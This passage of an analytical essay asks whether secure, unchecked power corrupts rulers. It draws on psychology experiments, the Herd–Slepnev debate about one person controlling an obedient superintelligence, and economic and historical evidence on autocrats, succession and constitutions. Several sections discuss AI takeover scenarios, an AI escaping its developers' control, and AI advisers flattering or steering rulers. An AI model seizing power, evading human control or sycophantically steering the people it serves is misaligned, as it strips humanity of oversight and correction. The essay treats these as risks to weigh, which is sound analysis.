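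The danger would be just as great if power only magnified character. Suppose that power leaves the average person unchanged but moves everyone else 20% further from the average, making kind people kinder and cruel people crueller. The share above the catastrophic line would again be 0.62%, but an experiment that compared only averages would find no effect. Zhu and colleagues' finding of no overall effect is therefore only mildly reassuring about supreme power.

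### Does any trait protect people?

The best-known candidate is moral identity, meaning how much being a moral person matters to someone's sense of self. In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues measured moral identity with a questionnaire, surveyed working adults and ran an experiment with about 100 students. Each student could take up to ten points from a shared pool. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning $100, but the pool would run out if the students took too many.

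Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about having power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5. Power seemed to make students with a strong moral identity more aware of the moral side of the decision, and the others less aware of it. If the two groups were equally large, the average would still be 6.5, so a researcher who ignored moral identity would conclude that power had no effect.

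This is some of the clearest support for the idea that power reveals character, and it fits an older result. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) found that people who were used to looking after others' needs behaved more responsibly when they felt powerful, while people who expected something in return behaved more selfishly. A world authority would benefit from favoring candidates who care about being moral, if it could identify them.

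But DeCelles and colleagues measured moral identity with people's own answers, which an ambitious candidate could fake. Their students made a choice about a few points, and nobody flattered or threatened them first. In Bendahan and colleagues' longer experiment, honest people behaved well at first, but power still made them behave worse over time. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, so the findings don't contradict each other. Another possible explanation is that good character helps at first and wears down later.

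Even a lasting moral identity would protect mainly against selfishness. If power makes a selfless fanatic more aware of the moral stakes as he sees them, it could make him more dangerous. The same could happen on a smaller scale to a decent ruler who became too sure of his own judgment.

Researchers have not found any trait that reliably keeps people from abusing great power when they hold it for decades. Finding one would require testing many future rulers before they took office, following them for most of their lives, and comparing them with similar people who never ruled. There are too few supreme rulers for that, and most would probably refuse the tests. The available evidence is good enough to justify preferring some candidates to others, but not to justify giving anyone power that other people cannot take away.

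## Would secure and unlimited power make a ruler better?

Every ruler in history has had something to fear. A king might die of an infection, and if he lost his throne, his enemies might torture him and kill his family. If such fear causes much of the harm that rulers do, a ruler with nothing to fear might be better than any before. A superintelligent machine that reliably obeyed one person could put someone in that position for the first time.

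In 2026, Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, and Vladimir Slepnev, who posts online as cousin_it, debated how risky this would be. They privately exchanged and revised drafts for about ten rounds over a month, and still disagreed when they published. Neither wants anyone to build an obedient superintelligence soon, but they disagree about whether, if people build one anyway, it would be worse to leave such AI in a few hands or to spread it among many.

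### Herd's argument

Herd gives his full case in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He thinks Lord Acton's saying describes a real pattern in history but gets the cause wrong. Competition for power corrupts, in his view, while "secure power probably purifies". He assumes that most people are "basically good", by which he means only that they wish others more good than harm. The rest of his argument has five steps:

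1. **Competition and fear make people worse.** Most monarchs risked death and torture, for themselves and their loved ones, if they lost their grip on power.
2. **Secure power removes both.** A ruler with a loyal superintelligence, and no rival who had one, would not need to fear a coup, an invasion or perhaps even old age.
3. **Generosity becomes almost free.** The ruler would not need other people's labour or land, and could make everybody rich with a single instruction.
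4. **An honest adviser corrects mistakes.** Human courtiers flatter rulers to protect themselves, but a superintelligence could tell the ruler the truth.
5. **Reflection improves values.** Over decades or centuries of safety, good advice and criticism, the ruler would refine his beliefs, and Herd expects this to matter more than the values he started with.

Herd supports the first steps with history. He argues that greed, ignorance and incompetence caused most of the suffering under past rulers, and sadism much less. In the Soviet "Ryazan miracle", a regional party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years, and then killed himself. Russian nobles, in Herd's account, exploited their serfs for money and were often harshest when they faced financial ruin. But he says that everything he knows about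 this period of serfdom comes from asking two AI models, so the example illustrates his argument but adds little support.

Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one such ruler at 90–99%. He gives a 1–10% chance that the person who gains control is truly horrible, which would make the outcome very bad. He writes that he has spent limited time on the subject and found almost no other close analysis of it, and that these guesses are as unreliable as the intuitions he criticises.

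The odds are also based on a single ruler who stays in power as long as he likes. If he aged and died like everyone else, the risk would return at each succession.

### Few hands or many?

Herd claims only that one-person rule is less dangerous than giving everybody an AI that could invent new weapons or build a still more powerful AI, not that it is safe. He compares such an AI to a gun that can turn into a nuke. Ordinary guns give each owner a small, fixed amount of power, so many owners can hold one another in check. But when any owner might suddenly become far stronger than the rest, whoever strikes first may win, and the most vicious people have the least reason to wait.

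Defenders would also need a defence against every kind of attack. Suppose such AI could invent twenty kinds of devastating weapon, and each kind has an independent 95% chance of having a good defence. The chance that all twenty have one is only 36%. Herd thinks preventing people from building the weapons would take something like Bostrom's panopticon, which would concentrate power again.

His conclusion applies only to AI that could threaten humanity's existence. He thinks wide access to weaker models may well make the world safer. He also says he would be undecided about whether a few groups or many should control such powerful AI if he were not worried about it escaping human control altogether, which becomes more likely as more groups race to build it.

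Slepnev replies that defences improve along with weapons. If someone makes a virus in a basement, another person's AI can find a cure. Police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone, and the US National Security Agency's AI can stop a cyberattack from a home computer. Larger weapons would be easier for powerful states to detect. He admits that somebody might still invent a basement machine that could destroy the world, but he considers the danger from unchecked rulers much more certain.

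This reply has two weaknesses. A cure may arrive too late against a weapon that needs to be used only once. Several of Slepnev's defences also depend on the state having much better AI than its citizens, and Herd points out that a state strong enough to stop every dangerous citizen could probably also crush any opposition. Small AIs might still make oppression harder, as Slepnev hopes, but they would not make citizens as powerful as their government.

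### How elites have treated people who could not resist

Slepnev's main evidence is that subjects have usually had it worse when their rulers had more power and answered to fewer people. He cites King Leopold II, who ruled Belgium and the Congo at the same time. Leopold was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese, so his character alone cannot explain the difference. That makes the comparison useful, although Leopold also had a financial motive in the Congo, where his regime forced people to collect rubber.

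Herd can answer that a ruler with a superintelligence would lack that motive, having no use for forced labour. Slepnev anticipates this by pointing out that the early United States did not need Native Americans' labour, yet settlers and soldiers drove them out anyway. Herd answers that the settlers wanted land, and a ruler with access to other planets would have plenty. Slepnev then imagines a ruler rich enough to easily spare something for his favourite creatures. With all our imperfections, we might not be his favourites. He could design new creatures, or keep the people he liked and discard the rest.

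A generous ruler could be dangerous too if he had strong views about how people should live. He might force gay people into conversion therapy, or try to create a "New Soviet Man", and nobody could refuse. If there were several rulers, Slepnev expects the ones who cared least about ordinary people to win, because resources used to help people could not be used to compete. Herd largely agrees about the danger of such competition, which is one reason he prefers a single ruler to a group of rivals.

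Slepnev illustrates the benefits of sharing power with India, where famines killed many millions under British rule and, he says, stopped with independence. Independent India did avoid famines on the colonial scale, though it had serious food shortages. The example supports giving people power over a government that affects them. It is weaker support for giving each of them a potential weapon, since Indians gained votes and a free press rather than weapons of mass destruction.

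### Would greed and fear go away?

One commenter on Herd's essay summed up its reasoning as "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The commenter argued that Herd shows only that powerful people usually hurt others for pleasure or profit, which is what bad people do. A decent person, in the commenter's view, would not hurt others even when tempted. Herd answered that profit would no longer matter to a ruler whose machines could outproduce everyone else, and that most powerful people still have more empathy than sadism.

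Herd is right that removing a temptation can make people behave better. But the commenter's objection still matters for temptations that abundance cannot remove, most clearly social status. Even a superintelligence that could build everyone a palace could not make everyone the most admired person in the world. Another commenter noted that many physically safe people today still worry constantly about what others think of them. A dictator might therefore try to control culture to protect his reputation.

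Herd accepts this as a real concern. He thinks social anxiety is much milder than the fear of being tortured to death, and that the simplest way to win admiration is to give people what they want. He adds that a ruler could instead have the machine make everybody think highly of him, which need not be very harmful in itself.

That possibility weakens his definition of a good outcome. Herd calls an outcome good if the people living in it approve and many of the most thoughtful people alive now would too. A ruler who could alter minds could guarantee the first kind of approval, and today's thoughtful people would have no vote. Herd does list mind control among the risks in his essay and says it seems intuitively evil.

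The argument that wealth makes generosity easier is stronger. If the economy grew a thousandfold and the ruler gave away 1% of it, everyone else would share ten times as much as the whole world produces now. In a common economic model, each doubling of wealth brings the same gain in satisfaction, so a ruler who gives away a small amount *G* from a fortune *W* loses satisfaction of about *G*/*W*. If the gift stays the same size and the fortune grows a thousandfold, the loss becomes a thousand times smaller. But giving away 1% of the fortune means losing about 0.01 however rich the ruler becomes. So great wealth makes it easy to give everyone a comfortable life, but no easier to give them a particular share of the world's resources.

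Slepnev doubts that the ruler would do even this much. He points out that rich countries could easily prevent much of their homelessness but do not. One critic of the generosity argument observed that powerful people also enjoy lording it over others, and great wealth makes that easy too. Herd thinks that the good urges would outweigh the bad ones on average. Even if they did, a ruler might wish nearly everybody well while hating one religion or ethnic group, and a superintelligence would let him act on that hatred as easily as on his kindness.

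Even if security does improve people, a ruler has to win power before he is secure. Herd agrees that the contest for power would favour bad people and make them worse. The ruler would then begin his reign at his worst, with complete power, and his subjects would have to survive until he improved.

### Would the adviser keep the ruler honest?

Slepnev expects rulers to choose an AI that agrees with them. He cites the US government's demand that the company Anthropic not let its AI restrict how officials could use it. A ruler whose AI flatters him might gradually come to see other people as less important than himself, and less real.

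Herd replies that a superintelligence would not flatter by accident, because a machine that could not tell truth from wishful thinking would be a weak superintelligence. The ruler would have to ask for flattery, and he would remember asking. Herd thinks somebody strong-willed enough to take over the world would probably see asking for flattery as a weakness. In a footnote, though, he concedes that people distance themselves from anyone who raises painful questions, and that this will lead rulers to explicitly tell their AI to be sycophantic.

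Rulers sometimes reject good advice. In 1959, China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward, the economic campaign that was causing a famine. Mao Zedong dismissed him, and the famine continued. A lack of information was only part of Mao's problem, since he punished a man who gave it to him. A ruler advised by a superintelligence could change its instructions instead of dismissing it.

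An adviser who never lied could still steer the ruler by choosing which truths to mention. One commenter imagined an AI that kept pointing out contradictions in the ruler's views and offering to help resolve them, which might lead him towards the kind of philosophy Herd favours. A different AI could tell him, just as truthfully, that he would feel more fulfilled if he studied Confucianism, Christianity or Scientology. Whoever trained the AI could therefore greatly influence what the ruler came to believe.

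Herd answered that he did not expect anyone's values to change. He wrote that the average person's values would produce good results when combined with great power and intelligence, and that the ruler need only tell the machine to make life better for people. This simplifies his case, but it conflicts with his essay's claim that the values a ruler starts with are unlikely to determine the long-term outcome. If values do not change, the future depends on who wins power, and the claim that security purifies people no longer adds much to his argument.

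### Would centuries of reflection help?

The same commenter argued that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve morally because something hurts or goes wrong, and they tend to try distracting themselves with entertainment and shopping first. A superintelligence could supply distractions that never stopped working. The commenter asked readers to imagine a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for, and who faces difficulty or matures only if he asks to. It would be very hard to predict what such a child would become, and an adult with unlimited power might be in much the same position.

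Herd finds it unlikely that a ruler would choose an unimaginative future and never change his mind. The commenter compared this view to that of a Christian who could not imagine anybody choosing a future without God and never turning to worship. The commenter also argued that a ruler might change himself for the worse before he changes his mind. If each year there is a small chance *g* that the ruler asks for help in becoming wiser, and a small chance *b* that he changes himself or his AI in a way that ends any prospect of wisdom, the chance that he asks for help first is about *g* / (*g* + *b*).

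| Yearly chance of the good request | Yearly chance of the bad change | Chance that the good request comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 3% | 25% |

Over centuries, one of the two changes is nearly certain to happen, but waiting doesn't improve the odds that it will be the good one. And if a ruler who has become wiser can still make the bad change later, he probably will if he reigns long enough. Herd's argument therefore holds only if the ruler's good values become permanent while his bad ones can still be corrected.

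Herd expects most people, after enough thought, to settle on "roughly libertarian utilitarianism", meaning they would keep a lot for themselves but otherwise want others to be free and happy. The commenter thought this prediction much too specific. The criticism is fair, because people who reflect carefully still disagree about ethics, and Herd offers no evidence that more time would lead them to agree.

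Some people would also try to avoid changing. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, David Althaus argues that fanatics would deliberately resist reflection because their ideologies forbid doubt. Some people with sadistic or psychopathic traits want to lose them, but others approve of them and regard empathy as weakness. The essay is a short argument without new data, but it describes the kind of ruler whom more time would help least. In an interview quoted in the discussion of the essay, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky said he saw no reason to assume that a head of state with really bad values would become nice after gaining wealth or power.

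Herd accepts part of this. By "purify" he means that rulers would make their beliefs and values more consistent, which he says is very good if those values are good overall and very bad if they are not. A kind but confused ruler might become wiser, while a cruel one might lose the stray sympathies that had restrained him. On this reading, secure power would magnify differences between people, much as some psychologists think ordinary power does, and choosing the right person would matter even more.

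### Would an AI ruler be worse?

A human ruler might use a superintelligence badly, and a superintelligence that ruled on its own could conceivably do better. Tom Davidson compares the two in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which the research group calls a rough note. He argues that current AI systems are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, he says, whereas developers can watch an AI closely during training and try to reward only good behaviour.

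A comparison of AI and human rulers should cover only those who would seize power, which most AIs and most people would never do. Suppose that people score 0 on average for moral quality, with a standard deviation of 1. AIs score 1 on average, but with a standard deviation of 2, because nobody knows how their training will turn out. If only those who score below −1 seize power, that is 16% of each group. The AIs among them average about −2.1, which is worse than the people's average of about −1.5, even though AIs in general score higher.

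Davidson thinks this picture exaggerates the danger from AI. An AI might take over because its developers failed to make it accept human control, yet still have absorbed good values. People who seize power are especially likely to have dark traits, and they may want revenge or enjoy cruelty. People are also more likely than AIs to make disastrous mistakes, though a ruler who followed an AI's advice could avoid them. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

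Davidson also concedes a point that supports Herd. Ruthless people often treat others badly because it helps them get ahead, so someone who already ruled the world and had plenty of everything would have less reason to. Davidson says only that this might make the ruler act more morally.

The main reply to Davidson is that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to end in human extinction. An AI that takes over has already failed to turn out as its developers intended, so it may have strange goals that leave no place for people. Even a terrible human ruler would probably want other people around, if only to admire or obey him, and their lives could improve if he died or changed his mind.

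Other commenters doubted that a human tyranny would be so easy to recover from. They argued that a ruler with a superintelligence would ask it how to stay in power and how to avoid dying. He might also come to prefer artificial companions who were funnier, more attractive and more loyal than any human, and then have little reason to keep people alive. These replies weaken the case for preferring a human ruler, but they also weaken Herd's case, because they describe what a perfectly secure person might do.

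Davidson's evidence comes mostly from AI systems that developers trained to be helpful and kind. He warns that future systems may learn mainly from automated tasks that reward productivity, which could give them goals with little value for people. How the two kinds of takeover compare therefore depends heavily on how well developers can control an AI's goals, which nobody yet knows for machines much more capable than people.

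### Is staying benevolent the same problem as sharing power?

An online critic of benevolent rule has made a more general claim that fits Slepnev's position. Suppose people build a powerful agent, human or machine, that is benevolent today. Its values might drift, and no mathematical proof rules this out, so people will want some way to influence it as it changes. If it drifts far enough, it will not want to be influenced. The ability to influence a powerful agent against its will is a form of power, so ensuring that the agent stays benevolent amounts to ensuring that others keep power over it.

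This claim goes slightly too far. A ruler might happen to stay good for a thousand years with nobody able to stop him, but his subjects could not be sure that he would, and safe power requires that assurance. Correcting him does not require equal power, since a court that can only block his decisions may be enough. The claim also counts against the AI that Slepnev would prefer, one that acts on human morality instead of obeying orders, because its values could drift too.

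The critic was answering a defender of benevolent rule, who had argued that the values of whoever holds power matter most, and that a balance between equals can make destructive wars more likely. The defender cited the years from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States was far stronger than any rival and wars between states were rare. But American dominance did not prevent mass killing in those years, which included the Rwandan genocide and a war in the Congo that killed millions. American presidents in that period also had nothing like the secure and unlimited power that Herd describes, because they had to win elections, leave office after two terms and deal with other countries that had nuclear weapons.

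## How have rulers with few checks governed, and what followed them?

No ruler has yet had the secure and unlimited power that Herd imagines, but many have governed without elections they could lose or courts that could overrule them. Economists have studied these rulers mostly through economic growth, because many countries have growth figures going back decades. Growth is a poor measure of benevolence, since a ruler can torture prisoners during a boom, or promote growth just to collect more tax. But admirers of benevolent autocrats usually cite prosperity as their main evidence, and economists can use growth figures to check whether such rulers bring it.

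### How much does one ruler matter?

Comparing growth under different rulers can mislead, because a slump may provoke a coup and a boom may keep a leader in office. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from causes such as heart attacks and plane crashes, whose timing has nothing to do with the economy. Their data included 105 national leaders who died in office after the Second World War. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because economic trouble might have prompted the killings, and had usable growth figures for 57 of the rest. For each death, they compared growth in the five years before with growth in the five years after, and tested whether the change was larger than the country's usual fluctuations.

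Economic growth changed detectably after autocrats died, but not after democratic leaders did. By one estimate, an autocrat one standard deviation better than average for the economy raised growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year, enough to make a country roughly 50% richer after 20 years than it would otherwise have been. China's growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after his death. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died.

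Replacing a democratic leader probably makes less difference than replacing an autocrat because any democratic leader who wants to, say, nationalise all land has to persuade a party, a parliament and eventually the voters. Democracies also choose their leaders differently and can remove bad ones more easily, and Jones and Olken could not fully separate these explanations. Their best evidence is that autocrats' deaths mattered most where there were no political parties or no legislature, which suggests that constraints on the ruler explain much of the difference.

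Growth rose after some leaders' deaths and fell after others, and the average change was close to zero. The study therefore shows that growth depends a great deal on who the autocrat is, but it leaves open whether autocrats are usually good or bad for growth.

### Are successful autocrats skilled or lucky?

People who favour strong rulers often point to the rapid growth of China, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, sorted 102 developing countries by average growth per person from 1960 to 2008.

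| | Big failure (below −0.5% a year) | In between | Big success (above 4% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | 10 | 70 | 9 |
| Democracies | 0 | 12 | 1 |

Nine of the ten big successes were autocracies, which is about what chance would produce, since 87% of all the countries were autocracies. The success rate is more relevant to choosing a form of government, and it was only about 10% for autocracies and about 8% for democracies. All ten big failures were autocracies. Easterly used each country's average political score for the whole period, so South Korea and Taiwan count as autocracies although both became democracies partway through. Failures also attract less attention. The *New York Times* published about seven times as many articles on the average successful autocracy as on the average failed one.

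Easterly argues that observers often mistake luck for skill. Growth in autocracies varies a lot from year to year under the same ruler, so anyone who identifies great autocrats by a run of good years will include many who were lucky. In Jones and Olken's data, about two-thirds of any unusual growth in the first five years after a leader's death disappeared in the next five. But Easterly estimates that luck would rarely move an autocracy's average growth over 25 years by more than 2.3 percentage points in either direction. Singapore grew 3 to 4 points faster than the world average for decades, which is hard to attribute to luck alone.

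Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, studied 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. They counted an autocrat as good for growth if the economy grew faster than average by a margin that only 2.5% of rulers would reach by chance. The share of autocrats who did so was 3.3%, which was not distinguishable from the 2.5% expected by chance. By the equivalent test, 6.8% were bad for growth, far more than chance would produce. The few successful autocrats also tended to take over economies that were already growing about as fast, whereas growth fell when the bad ones took power.

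This test probably misses some good autocrats, because a leader with only a few years of erratic growth can rarely pass it. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) found that few leaders of any kind had a statistically significant effect on growth, and that it is hard to tell which ones were good for it. If economists struggle to identify good autocrats from decades of records, people hoping to appoint one have even less evidence, because they must choose in advance.

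The evidence on average growth now leans towards democracy. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) studied 175 countries between 1960 and 2010 and estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% over the next 25 years. Countries tend to democratise after a slump, so an ordinary recovery could look like a benefit of democracy. To account for this, the study adjusted for each country's earlier income, compared countries that democratised with similar ones that did not, and used waves of democratisation within a region to predict which countries would change. All three methods gave gains of roughly 20 to 25%. Easterly's earlier review had found no robust difference in average growth, but 20% over 25 years is only about 0.7% a year, which is easy to miss in such erratic data.

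Not all autocracies do equally badly. Harris School of Public Policy's *Personalist penalty* describes research on 179 countries, which found that slower growth was concentrated in "personalist" regimes, where one person dominates. Autocracies with structured parties, legislatures or military constraints grew about as fast as democracies. This fits Jones and Olken's finding and suggests that checks within an autocracy can partly substitute for elections, at least in supporting economic growth.

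### Why the spread matters more than the average

Autocracies have produced both very good and very bad growth. Millemaci (2025) calls this the "autocratic gamble" in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term*. Lee Kuan Yew made Singapore rich. Jean-Bédel Bokassa spent about $30 million of public money on his coronation as emperor of Central Africa. According to Rizio and Skali, he also had schoolchildren arrested and killed for protesting against uniforms made by his wife's company.

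The gamble is worse than its average result because gains and losses multiply. If a good reign raises a country's income by 50% and a bad one cuts it by 40%, the average is a 5% gain. But a country that has one of each ends up 10% poorer, since 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After five of each, it is 41% poorer. A reign that ends in nuclear war or permanent tyranny multiplies everything by nearly zero, and no later ruler can make up for it. Separate countries at least spread this risk. Machel's land policy, for example, applied only to Mozambique, but under a world authority everyone would live with the same ruler's mistakes.

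Autocracy may not cause all of the extra spread. Easterly points out that autocracies have also tended to be poorer, more dependent on exporting commodities and more prone to civil war, all of which make growth erratic. But Jones and Olken's results show that individual rulers cause at least part of the extra spread.

### How rulers lose the truth

A ruler with few checks can order almost anything, but he learns the results from people whose careers, and sometimes lives, depend on pleasing him. This had deadly consequences in China's Great Leap Forward. In 1958, Mao's government moved the country's peasants into huge communes and set unrealistic targets for grain and steel. Officials who reported record harvests won praise, while those who voiced doubts risked punishment as "rightists". The government at first announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, but the true figure was about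 200 million.

The state took its share of grain on the basis of such reports, so small lies could add up to starvation. For example, a district that grows 100 tonnes and needs 70 to feed itself has enough left if the state takes a quarter. But if the report passes through five levels of officials and each adds 10%, the reported harvest grows to 161 tonnes. The state then takes a quarter of that, about 40 tonnes, and leaves the district with 60. Most of the officials might have told the truth if it had been safe.

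China was still exporting grain in 1959 as people starved. Most estimates of the death toll range from 15 million to 45 million. In a 2015 study, the economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that rural death rates during the famine were higher in regions that produced more food per person, the opposite of what one would expect. They blame a system in which the government took more grain from regions where it expected good harvests and could not adjust when harvests fell short. Rizio and Skali cite research that finds the famine was still harming education and growth decades later.

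Historians disagree about how much Mao knew about the famine during the Great Leap Forward. He dismissed Peng Dehuai, the minister who had criticised the campaign, which gave other officials even more reason to keep quiet. Papaioannou and van Zanden argue that such problems get worse the longer a dictator stays in office, partly because he hears less of the truth and because success changes his personality.

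The economist Amartya Sen contrasted China's famine with India's record after independence. He argued that no famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a reasonably free press. Newspapers warn the government that people are going hungry, and opposition parties and voters punish it if it does nothing. Famines usually affect a small part of the population, so a government that wants to prevent one can generally afford to.

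Critics have cited Bihar in India in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 as counterexamples, because people starved there under elected governments. A defender could say that these were not properly functioning democracies, or not true famines, but ruling out every counterexample this way would make the claim impossible to disprove. A free press is also better at exposing sudden starvation than everyday malnutrition. Sen himself calculated, with Jean Drèze, that ordinary deprivation in India caused more extra deaths every eight years than China's famine did in total. A more modest claim holds up well: a government facing a free press and competitive elections will find it very hard to let tens of millions of people starve.

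A modern ruler could measure harvests by satellite instead of relying on village officials as Mao did, but he would still need people who dared to tell him that his policy had caused a shortage. China's leaders after Mao could see that Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan had grown much richer under different policies. A world ruler who imposed one policy everywhere would have no such comparison to learn from.

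### The stationary bandit

Even a selfish ruler may have reasons to treat his subjects well. Olson (1993) developed this idea in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* after reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily, but most people in his territory preferred him to the roving bandits he drove out. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because another bandit would take whatever he left. A "stationary bandit" robs the same people every year through taxes, so he collects more if they have a reason to plant, save and build. He therefore benefits from limiting his taxes, stopping others from robbing or killing his taxpayers, and providing some public services.

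The ruler's interests still differ from those of his subjects. If he takes a third of all income, he will spend another dollar on roads only if it raises national income by at least three dollars, although the country would gain from any road that returned more than it cost. He also sets whatever tax rate brings in the most money. A majority of voters would choose a lower rate even if they were just as selfish, because they also earn wages and profits, which high taxes reduce.

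The ruler's restraint depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose a workshop is worth $100,000 and pays him $10,000 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, he gains more by taxing it than by seizing it only if he expects to rule for more than ten years. As age, illness or a plot brings the end of his rule closer, he has more reason to behave like a roving bandit. His subjects know this, and no court can hold him to a promise, so they may stop investing long before he starts seizing property. Olson thinks this is why people could sincerely say "long live the king", and why an heir the king cared about was good for them too.

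The evidence is mixed on whether dictators govern better when they expect to stay in power longer. *No Country for Old Men*, a study of dictators in 116 countries, found that growth slows as a dictator's time horizon shortens. But Jones and Olken found that neither a leader's age nor his years in office predicted how growth changed after he died. One possible explanation is that a long reign gives a ruler better incentives early on, when he has many years ahead of him, but leaves him with worse information after many years in power.

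A more basic objection is that many dictators want something other than revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) cites Stalin and Mao, who were stationary but did not behave like businessmen maximising profits. The incentive Olson describes would do little to restrain a ruler willing to sacrifice his tax revenue and his taxpayers for an ideology.

Olson thought that autocrats did most of their economic damage by pursuing military power, prestige and territory. A world ruler might do less of this damage, because he would have no rival states to arm against or conquer. But the ruler in Olson's model, a "stationary bandit", spares his subjects because he needs their work. If machines could do that work, as Bostrom fears, he would lose his selfish reason to keep them alive.

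### What follows a good ruler?

Rome had five unusually capable emperors in a row between 96 and 180 CE: Nerva, Trajan, Hadrian, Antoninus Pius and Marcus Aurelius. The historian Edward Gibbon thought people had never been happier than in this period, but it was also when Hadrian crushed a Jewish revolt with enormous loss of life. By the traditional account, each of the first four emperors adopted a capable adult as his heir. None of those four had a surviving son, so the adoptions may not have been a deliberate system for choosing rulers on merit.

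Marcus Aurelius, a Stoic philosopher and perhaps the closest Rome came to Plato's ideal ruler, made his son Commodus co-emperor when the boy was 15. Commodus became sole ruler in 180. He left much of the government to favourites, executed senators and performed as a gladiator, until conspirators at his own court had him strangled in 192. Five men claimed the throne the following year, and the civil wars lasted until 197. Marcus may have had no safe alternative. If he had passed over Commodus, rebels could have rallied around the rejected son, and a new emperor would have had a strong motive to kill him.

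In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) explain why succession is so dangerous for autocrats. If a ruler names no heir, nobles have little reason to stay loyal as he ages, because he cannot promise that anyone will reward them after he dies. If he names an heir of about his own age, the heir may have to seize the throne to enjoy it for long, whereas a young son can wait. They tested this on 961 monarchs who ruled in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 under three rules of succession.

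| Who inherits | Share of monarchs deposed by domestic rivals | Average reign |
|---|---|---|
| Eldest son (primogeniture) | 16% | 21.6 years |
| Whoever the elite elects | 49% | 12.4 years |
| Ruler's brother (seniority) | 57% | 9.1 years |

When Kokkonen and Sundell compared periods within the same state, the risk of deposition was still about 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. This suggests that the difference is not only due to stable states being more likely to adopt primogeniture. At the average reign lengths under each system, a thousand years would contain about 46 reigns under primogeniture and 110 under seniority, so primogeniture would give a succession far fewer chances to go wrong.

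Primogeniture made reigns stable, but it did not make rulers good. Kokkonen and Sundell write that it often produced inexperienced and inept monarchs. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* notes that election and inheritance by brothers had the advantage of producing adults who were readier for battle. Stable reigns also keep bad rulers in power for longer. An orderly succession would remove what the economist Bryan Caplan considers a main weakness of tyrannies.

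Competition between states helped primogeniture spread. All 11 states in the study that used only election or seniority had lost their independence by the end of the period, mostly through conquest. A world authority would not face this pressure.

Singapore is the strongest counterexample to the idea that good autocrats leave bad successors. Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister from 1959 to 1990. Goh Chok Tong succeeded him, followed by Lee's son, Lee Hsien Loong, in 2004 and Lawrence Wong in 2024, all without a coup or civil war. Singapore is now one of the world's richest countries per person, and its government is among the least corrupt.

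Singapore's record is less reassuring about unchecked power than it first appears. Lee stayed in the cabinet until 2011, so he could watch over his successors for two decades. His government had also held an opposition politician, Chia Thye Poh, without trial for 23 years. But Lee never had sole control of Singapore. Senior figures in the ruling party choose its leaders together, and the party has to win elections. The elections heavily favour the party, but when it lost ground in 2011, it changed its policies on housing and immigration. The city also depends on foreign investors and skilled workers, who would leave if the government started to rob them.

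## How long have constitutions and divided power held?

Singapore's government has had to worry about voters, party colleagues and investors who could leave. People who write constitutions try to create restraints like these on purpose, so that decent government depends less on who is in charge.

### Designing government for knaves

The Scottish philosopher David Hume advised in 1741 that when people design a government, "every man ought to be supposed a knave". He didn't think most people were knaves, but he thought they behaved worse in politics than in private, because a politician who serves his party can count on its approval and cares little what his opponents think.

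Assuming that any ruler may be a knave is useful because rulers change. Rules that restrain a knave also restrain a good ruler and slow some decisions, but rules that rely on good character fail under the first ruler who lacks it. The economist Bruno Frey has objected that constant distrust can drive out public spirit, so that honest officials who are treated as knaves start behaving like them. His objection may justify giving ordinary officials some discretion, but it is a weak reason to leave a supreme ruler unchecked, since a knave in that position could do much more damage.

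James Madison took a similar approach in *Federalist No. 51*, writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Each branch of government would have legal powers to resist the others, and the people in it would have personal reasons to use them. A US president can veto laws, for example, but Congress controls spending and can remove the president. A senator who wants influence has a reason to defend the Senate's powers. Madison also counted on the division of power between the national government and the states.

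These checks have different weaknesses. Elections remove a ruler only if people he doesn't control count the votes. Judges can declare an order illegal, but they have no troops and depend on other officials to obey them. State governments with their own taxes, police and courts give a president's opponents somewhere to organise. But in the American South, state governments also protected slavery and then segregation for generations.

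Armies are the hardest power to keep in check, because an army that can defend a government can also replace it. The US Constitution puts a civilian in command and forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so a president who wants to keep an army needs Congress to renew the money regularly.

### Who enforces the rules?

If a company breaks a contract, a court can send the police. A ruler who breaks the constitution may already command the police, so somebody else has to stop him.

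Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a problem of coordination among citizens. In a simple version of his model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups, A and B. The ruler first either respects both groups' rights or takes something from one or both of them. Each group then decides whether to resist, without knowing what the other will do. If both resist, the ruler falls and they suffer only the losses from resisting. If only one group resists, it suffers those losses and the ruler still wins.

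In the made-up example below, each group starts with 8 points. The ruler takes 3 from any group he robs, and a group loses 1 if it resists. A's final score is listed first.

| Who resists | Ruler robs both groups | Ruler robs only A |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |
| Only A | 4, 5 | 4, 8 |
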